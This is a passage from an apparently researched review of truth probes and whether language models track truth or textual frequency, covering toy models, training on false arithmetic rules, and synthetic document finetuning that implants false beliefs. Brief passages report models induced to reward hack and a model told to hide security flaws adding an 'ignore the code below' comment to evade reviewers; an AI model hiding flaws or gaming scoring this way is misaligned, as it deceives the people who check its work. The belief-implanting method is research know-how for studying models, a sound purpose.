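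OLMo-3 is another model with public copies saved during training. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that a truth probe's error on the 7-billion-weight version fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first training stage. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the model's answers. They gave it obviously true and false claims as labelled examples, then asked about surprising truths and common misconceptions. From one saved copy to another, the model switched back and forth between judging what is true and what merely sounds true. Although the two studies used different statements, they suggest that a truth signal can become easier to read while a model's use of it remains unstable.

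### Replacing every fact with a falsehood

In the toy world, g is only a list of the attributes that the program usually writes. Suppose the program usually gave a fixed wrong capital for each country, such as Rome for France and Madrid for Italy. The gain from tracking "truth" would still be H(ρ), and W would have the same structure, with Rome in place of Paris. The same circuit would mark "France Paris" as false. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that truth in their setup means the frequent attribute, and conclude that a truth direction can arise "without any built-in semantics".

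This is an exact version of the alternative systems objection. The paper's simplest model has 20 subjects and 20 attributes, which can be paired one to one in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. Each pairing is consistent and could serve as g. The training text determines which one the model learns, but nothing about the resulting circuit shows whether it is the right one. Even if every "fact" were false, a probe could still be perfectly accurate by the program's labels, and steering could still work perfectly.

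So the signal follows the most frequent answer in the corpus, even if that answer appears in a minority of texts. If ρ were 0.1, nine texts in ten would contain random attributes. With 512 attributes, the correct one would still follow its subject about 10% of the time, and each wrong one less than 0.2% of the time. The correct answer would stand out for the same reason that Lewis's independent witnesses are convincing. On real text, a circuit like this one would usually be right about simple questions, but the connection between its answers and the world would depend entirely on why those answers became frequent.

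The argument does not show that a real text-only model is limited to tracking frequency. Replacing every fact is easy in the toy world because the facts are independent of one another. In real text, someone who changed the capital of France to Rome would also have to alter biographies, maps and train timetables, or leave contradictions that a model could learn to use.

### Truthful personas

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed a related explanation, the "persona hypothesis", in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. On this hypothesis, a model learns to recognise groups of sources and represents what the reliable ones have in common as a truthful persona. Reliable sources may share a formal style, for example, or agree on certain facts. The persona could explain how the model connects truths about vaccines with truths about astronomy, since the same kinds of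 source state both. Ravfogel and colleagues present their hypothesis as a simpler version that does not need differences in style.

Joshi and colleagues tested Alpaca, a model tuned to follow instructions, on questions that have popular wrong answers. A probe given only the question could predict somewhat better than chance whether Alpaca would answer truthfully, which suggests that the model had already inferred what kind of source would be answering. Training it on truthful answers to some questions raised its rate of truthful answers to unrelated ones from 39% to 74%. But many of the questions contain a false assumption, so the right answer is often "no", and a model could learn that pattern without any notion of a reliable source. On a separate set of misconceptions, the truthful rate rose only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, though training on untruthful answers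 lowered it to 31%.

The researchers also trained small transformers on equations attributed to four named agents. Every operator had two definitions, such as addition and subtraction, and they chose at random which would count as true. In one corpus, two agents nearly always used the true definitions and the other two nearly always used the false ones. A probe could then predict whether the model would give the true answer, even for operators it had not been trained on. The probe did worse, and its results varied more, when each agent was truthful about different operators.

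In a similar experiment with more agents, the model appeared to compute both answers and then choose between them. Probes recovered the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time, whether the equation came from a truthful or an untruthful agent. They recovered the answer to an unrelated operation less than half the time.

In the four-agent world, true answers are no more frequent than false ones, because the two groups of agents are the same size and about equally consistent. The researchers could swap the labels "true" and "false" without changing the training text. The probe therefore tracks which group of sources would endorse an answer. Real sources are less symmetrical, because unreliable ones often make different mistakes from one another. The persona hypothesis needs some such difference to explain why the group a model picks out should be the truthful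 one. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the shared features might be spurious.

### One relation and random errors

Ravfogel and colleagues' toy world contains only one kind of fact, and they trained each model on a single relation, such as where people work, even in their experiments with English sentences. Their results therefore do not explain why a direction found in number comparisons also works on Spanish vocabulary, or why *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found a mixture of general and domain-specific directions. A circuit that compares one stored answer with one observed answer also has no obvious way to check a claim that follows from several facts, such as a count of cities.

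The assumption that errors are random matters most for the question of truth and consensus. Most people who get the capital of Australia wrong say Sydney, not a random city. A popular error like this gives the model a second frequent answer to store, but the simple cancellation works only when there is one. Experiments that train models on systematically false answers can test what happens in that case.

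## Training on contradictory answers: random errors and a consistent false rule

Krestnikov (2026), in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, trained transformers on mathematics in which half of the solutions were wrong. In some corpora the errors were random, and in others one false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem. The corpora with false rules are an experimental counterpart of the alternative systems objection, because they contain two equally common and equally regular systems that contradict each other.

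### One problem, two solutions

The main corpus contains 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each appears with a correct worked solution and a wrong one. For "Expand and simplify 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x", the correct answer is 2x + 15. In the random version of the corpus, a slip at one step might give 2x + 11, and the wrong solution to the next problem would contain a different slip. In the consistent version, every wrong solution to a problem of this kind follows the false rule a(b + c) = ab + c, which gives 2x + 5.

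Krestnikov at first compared the probabilities a model gave to the correct solution and to one wrong solution, and counted how often the correct one was more probable. This pairwise accuracy is misleading when a problem allows many errors. Suppose half the solutions in the corpus are correct, the rest are split evenly among ten possible errors, and the model copies these frequencies. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each error 5%. Pairwise accuracy is then 100%, although the model does not favour correct solutions over errors as a whole. With one false rule, the correct and false solutions each get 50% and tie.

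The revised paper uses a better measure. A program lists every error that could have appeared for a problem, and the score is the correct solution's share of the total probability:

share = C / (C + E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ),

where C is the probability of the correct solution and the Es are the probabilities of the errors. Copying frequencies gives 50%, however many errors there are.

The same arithmetic explains how a model can become more accurate than its sources without a preference for truth. *Transcendence* (2024) describes an expert who picks an answer at random with probability ρ and otherwise answers correctly. If ρ is 0.6 and there are ten possible answers, the expert is right 46% of the time and gives each wrong answer 6% of the time. A model that learned these frequencies and always wrote the most probable answer would be right every time. With several experts, as *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*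 (2025) explains, this works as long as their errors are uncorrelated. If the wrong answers all followed one false rule, that rule's answer would be the most probable, at 54%, and the same model would always be wrong.

### What the models preferred

The table gives results for the main corpus and for a second corpus in which each problem appears only once, with either a correct or a wrong solution.

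| Weights in the model | Main corpus, random errors: pairwise accuracy | Main corpus, random errors: share | Second corpus, random errors: share | Second corpus, consistent errors: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72% | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 84% | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 89% | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 87% | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

At 86 million weights, correct solutions had a 59.0% share against random errors, a much smaller preference than the pairwise figure of 87% suggests. Against the consistent rules in the main corpus, their share ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%, depending on model size. These shares below 50% did not reflect a preference for falsehood, because the false solutions were slightly shorter and shorter texts tend to be more probable. On problems whose two solutions had equal length, the correct solutions' share ranged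 from 46.7% to 49.3%.

The smaller models' low shares against random errors do not show a preference for error either. In a related test, Krestnikov trained models on correct solutions only, so their share should have been 100%. The largest reached 99.7%, but the smallest reached only 64.1%, because it had not learned the mathematics well and gave some probability to errors it had never seen. Poor mathematics can therefore explain a share below 50% but not one above it.

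Outnumbering the correct solutions had different effects in the two cases. When the corpus contained four different random errors for each correct solution, the model with 86 million weights gave correct solutions a share of 36%, well above the 20% that copying frequencies would give. When 60% of solutions followed a consistent false rule, a model with 3.5 million weights favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90% of pairs. (Pairwise accuracy is fair here, since there is only one false solution to compare.)

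One single-rule corpus was an exception, from a separate series in which the false rule used a stored list of 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. With one constant, correct solutions had a share of 55.6% at 86 million weights and a larger share in smaller models. Krestnikov leaves open which properties of a rule decide the outcome, so nobody can yet say that training never favours the truth over a single consistent falsehood.

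### When the model can predict the error

Another experiment varied how easily a model could predict which error would appear. The false answer to a multiplication problem was the true product plus an amount from a fixed list of ten. In one corpus, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which amount to add, and a model could learn this pattern. In another, the amount depended on the sum of all the numbers in the problem, and no model learned the pattern. Krestnikov used larger models in this experiment, tested them on new problems, and compared correct answers with the same set of possible errors in every row except the second.

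| How the corpus chose its errors | Share, 474 million weights | Share, 3.08 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| One consistent rule | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| By one digit | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| By the sum of all the numbers | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| No errors in the corpus | 97.2% | 99.0% |

Correct answers had an advantage only when the model could not predict the error. The results for errors determined by one digit are harder to interpret. In the smaller model, the correct answer had about 43% of the probability, compared with about a quarter for the false answer that the corpus would have used and about a third for all other false answers combined. The correct answer's low share may mean that the model had shifted towards the false system, or only that it was less sure of the correct answer. The saved results are not enough to tell which.

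Predictability is a much weaker property than coherence as philosophers understand it, and a false system only has to produce the same kind of error every time to compete with the truth in training. Krestnikov also trained a model on rules that made every sum one too large and every difference two too small. On these rules 5 + 3 is 9, but 9 − 3 is 4, so addition and subtraction no longer undo each other. The model still favoured correct solutions in only 49.0% of pairs. Even one of the main "coherent" rules, which replaces a × b with a × (b − 1), makes 2 × 3 equal 4 and 3 × 2 equal 3.

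This counts against the idea that training on text rewards coherence in general, as well as the idea that it rewards truth. But Krestnikov measured only the probabilities of solutions and did not fit probes, so the experiments don't show what a truth direction in these models would follow.

### The explanation that Krestnikov withdrew

The paper's title comes from a theory about data compression. A model's loss, with logarithms to base 2, is the number of bits needed to encode the text using the model's predictions, so training to reduce the loss is also training to compress. A few short rules describe correct mathematics, whereas random errors have to be recorded separately for each problem. The first version of the paper, from March 2026, concluded that training favours truth to the extent that the false alternative takes longer to describe.

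The main support for the theory was an experiment that raised the number of false rules for each type of problem from one to ten. Pairwise accuracy rose from 46.6% to 88.3%, as the theory predicted. But adding rules also increases the number of possible errors, which lowers the probability of each one. The correct solutions' share, which is the better measure, fell from 47.9% to 38.7%. Longer lists of constants did not raise it either.

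Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that preference for truth grows with the length of the false system's description. Krestnikov also withdrew the claims that consistent errors push correct solutions below chance, which was an effect of length, and that the preference against random errors exists at every model size. Compression motivated the experiments and remains one interpretation of them, but they do not show that it is the mechanism. A learnable choice of error is easier to predict and also takes less space to store, and no experiment in the paper separates these two effects.

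### Wikipedia with the names exchanged

Mathematics is an unusual subject, so Krestnikov also altered Wikipedia paragraphs by swapping names, dates and numbers. In the consistent version, each name, date or number always had the same replacement, so the altered paragraphs agreed with one another about as well as the originals did. Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text favoured the original version of a new paragraph over the altered one in only 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs.

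With random replacements, the figure was about 70%, but Krestnikov draws no conclusion from it. A typical paragraph contained eight replaced items, so it had a huge number of possible false versions, and a model that copied frequencies would have succeeded in nearly every comparison.

The result for consistent replacements is also weaker evidence than it looks, because these models had learned very little. Krestnikov trained some of them only on unaltered paragraphs and tested them on new paragraphs with a single exchanged name. On the 25 problems where the two versions had equal length, the real name got only about 70% of the probability, although nothing in training had favoured the false one. A model that has barely learned where Paris is has little basis for detecting that an article puts it in the wrong place. A much larger model, trained on a whole encyclopedia, might detect conflicts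 that these models missed.

### Other models trained on consistent errors

*Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) trained models to make specific mathematical mistakes. The models needed 2,000 correct examples of each type of problem to solve 90% of problems correctly, but they picked up many misconceptions from far fewer examples, though others took more. They also began to get other problems wrong by applying a misconception where it wasn't relevant. More balanced training restored much of the lost accuracy for most misconceptions. A model can therefore apply a false rule beyond the kinds of problems where the training text used it, and the rule can then conflict with what the model has already learned.

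When the text names its sources, a model may use them to choose between consistent systems. In another experiment with arithmetic agents, Joshi and colleagues trained a model on data from three agents who used all four operators and four newcomers who used only three. They then tested which definition of the remaining operator the model predicted for each newcomer. When two of the original agents were reliable about everything and the third about nothing, the model predicted the true definition for the truthful newcomer and the false one for the untruthful newcomer. When each original agent was right about a different pair of operators, the model predicted the false definition even for the most truthful newcomer, as the original agent who most resembled that newcomer had used it. The training data included the true definition of every operator, but no group of sources linked these definitions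 together.

### Do truths hang together?

Real falsehoods seldom form a complete system, which is the main reason to expect a model trained on ordinary text to do better. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has defended this view, and Queloz quotes his remark that "all the true things are connected in the world", whereas lies do not fit in. If that is right, Krestnikov's false rules survived because each applied to its own type of problem, where there was little to contradict it.

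As Queloz explains, this hope assumes that truths are consistent and also support one another closely enough that someone could recover a missing one from the rest. Nicholas Rescher's example is a three-by-three grid containing a single x. If a list of truths about the grid loses the statement "the x is not in the third column", that statement can still be inferred. The list still includes the statements that there is exactly one x, that it is not in the first or third row, and that it is not in the third column of the second row, which together imply the missing one. A model that used such links could fill gaps in its training text and also detect errors, because an error would conflict with what the other statements imply.

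Some of Krestnikov's results support this reply. Krestnikov added steps to the corpus that checked a solution against another type of mathematics, and the false rules conflicted with these checks. For example, the rule that makes 6 × 7 equal 36 fails when 36 is divided by 6, which gives 6 instead of 7. Models with 3.5 million weights favoured correct solutions in 71% of pairs with these checks and 47% without them. At 86 million weights, the figures were 61% and 51%. Krestnikov reports only pairwise accuracy for this experiment, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

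Logic alone does not determine which statement to give up when two conflict. Queloz describes a medieval argument, known as Burley's principle, that a single falsehood can overturn any truth. "Either Paris is in France or Lisbon is not on the coast" is true, because Paris is in France. Someone who then denies that Paris is in France but keeps the either-or statement must conclude that Lisbon is not on the coast. Queloz takes this as a warning that a model could build a web of falsehoods from one mistake. But the person could equally drop the either-or statement and still believe that Lisbon is on the coast. There are many consistent ways to accommodate a falsehood, which is the point of the alternative systems objection.

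Queloz answers with the analogy of a detective whose witnesses have agreed on a false story. Sooner or later the story contradicts something the detective has firmly established, and the witnesses lose their credibility. This describes well how coherence helps an investigator, but the detective can also inspect the scene. For a model, Queloz suggests that certified authoritative sources could break ties between equally coherent accounts. That would work, but it adds information about where a text came from, which training on bare text does not supply.

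A model can learn to favour a source because other texts agree with it, and can apply that preference to new subjects. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) trained LLaMA-2-7B further on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people, attributed to two groups of invented newspapers. For some of the people, additional biographies supported one group's version or the other's. When the groups had equal support, the model showed almost no preference between them. When one group had most of the support, the model also preferred that group's version of *other* people's lives, for which each group had only one biography. Before any such training, the model already favoured facts in a newspaper style over facts in the style of a novel, in 64% of comparisons. However, a preference learned from agreement with most of the text would also favour a source that repeated a popular error.

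A falsehood can also prevail on a single point without being part of a complete system. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), on extracting scientific data from published papers, gives the example of a unit convention that every paper using it misreads in the same way. When such an error is in the majority, no purely statistical method can distinguish it from the truth. The paper proposes using physical laws and provenance instead. A physical law can expose the error by connecting the value to other quantities, as in Amodei's web, and checking provenance is the attention to origins that Schlick asked for.

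How far current models use the connections between truths is uncertain. Queloz distinguishes producing a coherent answer from using the coherence of the facts to find it, and thinks that current training encourages the second only indirectly. Wen and colleagues found that models switch during training between what is true and what merely sounds true, which suggests that they do not rely on these connections consistently.

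### Where truth may not form a system

Queloz's main criticism is that the argument may fail for values even if it succeeds for geography. The criticism relies on value pluralism, defended by Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, which holds that there are many distinct values, that some of them conflict, and that no common scale settles every conflict. For example, kindness may favour telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, while honesty counts against it. When two claims about geography conflict, at least one is mistaken, but on the pluralist view two conflicting claims about what someone ought to do can both be right, and a person who acts on one is left with regret about the other.

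If so, a model could not infer missing truths about values from the ones it had learned, the way it could with the grid. Removing conflicts from its training text would make matters worse, because some of those conflicts would be part of what it should learn.

Utilitarians and Kantians reject the premise, because utilitarians measure every apparent conflict by a single value and Kantians hold that genuine duties never conflict. The pluralist's truths also may not be inconsistent, since "honesty counts against this lie" and "kindness counts in favour of it" do not contradict each other. But they don't support each other either, and nobody could infer one from the other, which is enough for Queloz's point about filling gaps. If the stronger claim that some truths about values conflict is also right, a signal that followed coherence would reject some of those truths even in a corpus without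 errors.

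## Teaching a trained model false facts

Krestnikov's models had learned too little for a false rule or an exchanged name to conflict with much. A model trained on trillions of tokens has learned far more that a falsehood can contradict. Researchers can train such a model further on text that asserts a falsehood, then check whether its answers and truth-probe scores change. The world stays the same, so any change must come from the text.

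The usual method is synthetic document finetuning. A language model writes thousands of varied documents that take a false claim for granted, and researchers continue training a finished model on them. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, April 2025) gave the first full account of the method, taking most of the procedure from two slightly earlier studies that had used such documents as a tool for other experiments. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues) had also found that documents discussing a model's tendency to exploit flaws in how its work is scored could make it do so more or less often, even though none of them demonstrated the behaviour. Anthropic has since used the method to teach Claude the principles it should follow (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why*,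 2026).

### Writing a world in which the claim is true

The procedure has four steps.

1. The researchers write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. It includes background, supporting reasons and consequences.
2. They draw a list of key facts from the description. For each fact, a language model lists kinds of document that might mention it, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers.
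3. The language model plans and writes many documents of each kind, then criticises and revises them.
4. A program trains the target model to predict the documents token by token, as in its original training.

The first step puts the alternative systems objection into practice. If the false claim is that gravity follows an inverse-cube law, the description can include whether a year would still last as long, just as the story of Jane Austen's hanging can include a family that burned her letters. The description can also include invented observations. For the false claim that traders unconsciously set prices according to the Fibonacci sequence, it cites invented brain scans and an invented analysis of 14 million trades. After training, the model cited both as evidence when someone asked whether finance students should take psychology courses. This false system therefore included its own assurances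 about observation, as BonJour had conceded one could.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims, mostly in separate copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. For each claim, they trained the model on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each (20 million tokens in all), which cost about $80 to generate. They mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages because a model trained only on the documents tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. Meta had already trained Llama to follow instructions, so its training was not limited to predicting text, but the researchers presented the false claims only as text to predict.

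They sorted the claims by plausibility. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its original training text ends.

| Kind of claim | Example | Conflict with the original training text |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of the event |
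| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic knowledge |

Slocum and colleagues compared synthetic documents with two other methods, prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 sets of instructions designed to convince the model of the claim, and the researchers used the most effective set. AlphaEdit alters selected weights to replace one association with another, for example by linking France to Rome instead of Paris. It works on single sentences, so the researchers had to break each description into a list of separate edits.

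### Baking cakes at 450°F

One of the false claims is that cakes bake best at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Wang and colleagues classify this claim as egregiously false.

The first group of tests checks whether a model uses the claim when nobody asks about it. Slocum and colleagues asked the trained model to write software for a smart oven, explain temperature-related safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot their ovens run. Its sample answers followed the 450°F claim. Across all 24 claims, both prompting and synthetic documents affected indirect tasks like these, though less for egregious claims. AlphaEdit mostly failed to affect them. When the researchers used more kinds of document but kept the total at 40,000, the claim influenced answers to indirect questions much more, while answers to direct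 questions hardly changed.

Slocum and colleagues also implanted the cake claim in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and instructed it to check for contradictions with its other knowledge. In one example, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F is common advice, but it answered 450°F after almost 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Across six implanted claims, more reasoning made almost no difference, and the model switched between the implanted claim and the true one partway through in at most 10% of cases.

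Other tests challenge the implanted claim directly. The paper's example is a false report that Kansas voters passed an anti-abortion amendment in August 2022 by 52% to 48%, when in fact 59% voted against it. The researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles, but it still answered that the amendment had passed. They then asked it what was wrong with a passage reporting the false result. It disputed a detail about a six-week abortion ban but accepted the result. A model given the claim in a prompt gave the real result in both tests. In longer debates, too, models trained on documents kept most of their implanted claims and often argued that their opponent should accept them too.

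Egregious claims held up less well when challenged. The model trained on inverse-cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. Another egregious claim was that human reviewers skip any code that follows a comment such as "ignore the code below". Slocum and colleagues' model agreed with this claim in 80% of answers to open questions. When Wang and colleagues showed their own trained model the true and false descriptions side by side, it almost never chose the false one. Yet when they instructed this model to hide security flaws in its code, it sometimes added the "ignore" comment, apparently relying on the claim it rejected in the side-by-side comparison.

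### Truth probes after the training

Wang and colleagues also fitted a difference-of-means probe to Marks and Tegmark's sentences about Spanish words, using Claude 3.5 Haiku. The probe was about 95% accurate on cities and number comparisons. After the model was trained on the false documents, the probe classified many statements of the implanted claims as true and many statements of the facts they replaced as false, even though it had been fitted to sentences on a different subject.

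Slocum and colleagues got a similar result with a probe fitted to general knowledge, except on the most egregious claims. The lower scores for the original facts suggest that the probe measured more than familiarity, since training on 450°F should make that figure more familiar without making 350°F look false. But prompting also led this probe to score false claims as true, even though prompted models often dropped the claims when challenged. A high score from an ordinary truth probe is therefore weak evidence that a model has firmly adopted a claim.

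In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues trained probes adversarially, trying to find a direction that would expose the implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 facts they had not implanted in the test. They fitted each probe to 59 of the 60 claims and tested it on the remaining one. Because some of the implanted claims were true, the probe could not succeed just by recognising material from the synthetic documents.

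The adversarial probes missed every false claim about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. They caught the other two, as well as the subtle and egregious claims, but they may have caught some of these because of how the documents presented them rather than because the model disbelieved them. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web text does, and when the researchers examined one probe, they found that it relied partly on how normal a text seemed. Trained models also often stated the implanted claim when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs.

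*Believe It or Not* reports most of its results by category, while *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts* gives probe scores for individual egregious claims in two smaller Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion weights. Scores range from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The last column gives scores for statements that the claim should make more likely, such as a change to school science courses after the discovery of a dwarf planet.

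| Implanted claim | 3 billion weights, before and after | 8 billion weights, before and after | Related statements, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| False baking instructions, including 450°F | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 |
| Astronomers found a new dwarf planet in 2024 | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 |
| The results of mathematical expressions depend on location | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 |

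In the larger model, the baking claim's score rose by 0.38 but remained just below the midpoint, and the scores of related statements did not rise with it. Related statements' scores moved in the expected direction only for the mathematics claim. If the signal tracked coherence, the change should have spread more widely. But the mathematics claim scored 0.68 before the model was trained on any false facts, which suggests that the probe was unreliable on such unusual statements.

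The training also affected the scores of plainly true and false statements on other subjects. In the larger model, the difference between their average scores fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. The change of subject, rather than the falsehoods, could explain much of this drop, because training on mathematics texts also lowered the difference, to 0.75. Training on ordinary dialogue left it at 0.88.

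### Does the probe follow text, or does coherence limit it?

The simplest reading of these experiments is that the probe tracks what the text says. The score for 450°F rose although nothing about real ovens had changed. The claims about events after the cutoff are the clearest case, because the original corpus contained nothing about those events. Once the documents had supplied a false account, even a probe built to expose falsehoods could not distinguish it from a true one. A model whose only evidence is text cannot detect a false account if its training data contained nothing earlier on the subject.

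However, training on false text doesn't always implant the claim, and the claims that conflict with the most other knowledge are the hardest to implant. Inverse-cube gravity conflicts with planetary orbits and with every textbook calculation based on Newton's law, whereas a golfer's decision to stay with his tour conflicts with hardly anything except reports of what he did. This suggests that the need for coherence with everything else the model has learned limits what new text can teach it. The effect of varied documents also fits this reading, because variety connects the claim to more subjects. Slocum and colleagues also found that making the documents agree better with the description strengthened the implanted claim much more than making them look realistic did, which is consistent with the same reading.

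How often the training text states a fact could also explain this resistance. Textbooks state the inverse-square law many times, so 20 million tokens may be enough to outweigh reports of a single golfer's decision but not everything written about the law. Slocum and colleagues found that, on most tests, the probability the original model gave to the false answer accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in how firmly the claim took hold. But that probability reflects both how often the corpus contradicts a claim and how badly the claim fits with everything else. Egregious claims also took hold better with more documents, as we would expect if quantity mattered.

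The subtle claims are the best evidence for coherence. Few people write about how Roman concrete repairs itself, so few texts directly contradict a false claim about it. Yet the adversarial probes detected the subtle claims and missed three about recent events that the original corpus had covered. However, this comparison involves few claims, and the surprised tone of the documents may have helped the probes. A better experiment would compare falsehoods that many pages contradict but that affect little else with falsehoods that few pages mention but that would require revising much of a subject if they were true.

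Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims, two of them egregious, in models with 1 to 72 billion weights, and the larger models accepted them at least as readily as the smaller ones. GPT-4.1, the most capable model they tested, accepted them especially well, although they trained it on conversations instead of documents. If models checked new claims against a web of connected truths, as Amodei's remark suggests they might, larger models should have resisted better, though they may simply learn more from the same documents. Models do resist egregious claims to a limited extent, but neither greater size nor more reasoning strengthened that resistance much in models from 2025.

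### Does the model believe what it learned?

Slocum and colleagues suggest that a model genuinely believes an implanted false claim if truth probes classify it as true. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why it is risky to assume that a model believes what researchers have tried to teach it. To test a lie detector, researchers need examples in which a model asserts something it believes to be false, so they must first know what it believes. Smith and colleagues argue that training a model to have a particular belief doesn't solve this problem, because finding out what the trained model believes is about as hard as finding out what any other model believes.

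A model's answer may be only a learned response. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden. It may be trying to make its owner think it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. To tell which, one has to see what the dog does when the situation changes, for instance when the owner is clearly sceptical. The smart oven and the bakery budget are tests of this kind, and they make it unlikely that the cake claim is a simple reflex.

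A second difficulty is that context can change what a model believes. If the gravity model uses the inverse-cube law in a physics problem and rejects it in a critique, it might be insincere in one answer, or sincere in both because the prompts put it in different states. Smith and colleagues think the question may not have a definite answer for current models. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, are more optimistic. They find that steering along truth directions reliably changes behaviour and that the directions are moderately coherent, which they regard as enough for belief on some philosophical accounts. But these are average results, which can leave an individual case like the gravity model unsettled.

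### A deceived historian

Suppose a forger replaces every record of Jane Austen's death, and a historian who reads the forgeries concludes that she was hanged. The historian's belief came from forged papers, but it is still a belief about Austen, and it is false. Similarly, the documents' effect on a truth probe shows where the model gets its evidence, but it doesn't show that the state the probe detects has nothing to do with truth. Any representation of truth that depends on text can be wrong when the text is false.

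One difference between a misled representation of truth and a mere record of what is written in documents is how each should change when the forgery is discovered. The historian would stop believing that Austen was hanged, but would still believe that the archive contains that claim.

Slocum and colleagues ran an experiment close to this test. They began every synthetic document with a notice that it was fake and intended to make models believe something false. In one version, they also listed the false parts. The notices made the model adopt egregious claims less strongly but had little or no effect on other claims, although the model easily recognised the documents as false when asked about them. Replacing the experts and institutions in the documents with more or less credible ones also made no clear difference. This looks more like a record of assertions than like the historian's belief,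 and it shows little of the attention to origins that Schlick described. Still, people sometimes remember a rumour, forget the warning that came with it, and end up with a false belief about the world.

When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that told it to treat a claim as true while knowing it was false, the claim did not take hold once they removed the instruction. The model had apparently learned a role rather than a fact, which may also happen when researchers train a model to play a persona and then apply truth probes to it. Slocum and colleagues also created situations in which a false answer would cause real harm. A model that was only pretending then gave up many of the subtle claims and the claims about events before its training cutoff. A model trained on synthetic documents kept them more often, as one would expect of someone who had been deceived.

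A deceived person should also respond to better evidence. When a simulated web search returned the true description, the trained models often abandoned the implanted claim. But the original model, which had never seen the synthetic documents, accepted the false description from a search about as readily as the trained models accepted the true one.

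## Past beliefs, misconceptions and outdated facts: where text and world disagree

Text can disagree with the world even when nobody has written false documents on purpose. Nineteenth-century physics books state that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. Some people insist that the Moon landing was filmed in a studio, cartoons show fictional cities, and news articles from 2022 name a governor of Pennsylvania who left office in 2023. Researchers can use such cases to check whether a truth probe's score follows the text or the world. How much they can learn from a case depends mainly on whether the corpus also contains the correction.

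### What Darwin would have believed

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black) uses two kinds of false statements. "Past beliefs" are those a given historical figure would probably have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Charles Darwin. "Matched falsehoods" are on similar topics, but the figure would have rejected them. The researchers had Claude write 120 of each kind for ten historical people, including Marie Curie and Thucydides, and for five generic characters, such as a Victorian spiritualist. Since all the statements are false, a model that responds differently to the two kinds must be responding to something other than truth.

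In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained to distinguish past beliefs from matched falsehoods was right 95.2% of the time. Its direction had a cosine similarity of −0.003 with the truth direction, about the same as two random directions would have. Ordinary cosine similarity can mislead, but scores from a truth probe fitted to Marks and Tegmark's sentences also suggest that the model represents past acceptance separately from truth. The truth probe's average score was 0.41 for true statements that people already accepted in the past, −1.10 for past beliefs, and −0.97 for matched falsehoods, so past acceptance did not raise a false statement's score.

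The 95.2% may be weaker evidence than it seems. Claude was asked for superseded theories in one case, and for invented events and long-debunked ideas in the other. A probe could separate the two by recognising famous abandoned theories, without representing who believed them.

The researchers then gave the model a prompt describing each character, and it took on the right identity every time. The prompt raised the truth scores of past beliefs by 0.86 relative to matched falsehoods, on the probe's raw scale. When the researchers also trained the model on 300 answers in character, the relative increase was 0.93, but it came mainly from a fall in the scores of the matched falsehoods, while the scores of the past beliefs hardly changed.

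To compare stronger kinds of training, Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled the scores so that ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They also had the model state a falsehood and then challenged it ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree"), or asked a question whose answer depended on the falsehood.

| Training | Rise in truth score | Stood by the falsehood | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
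| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Character training is a longer procedure in which the researchers write a short account of the character's outlook, train the model towards answers that fit this account, and then train the model on the character's descriptions of itself. Character training also made the model deny modern discoveries more often, by 37.5 percentage points.

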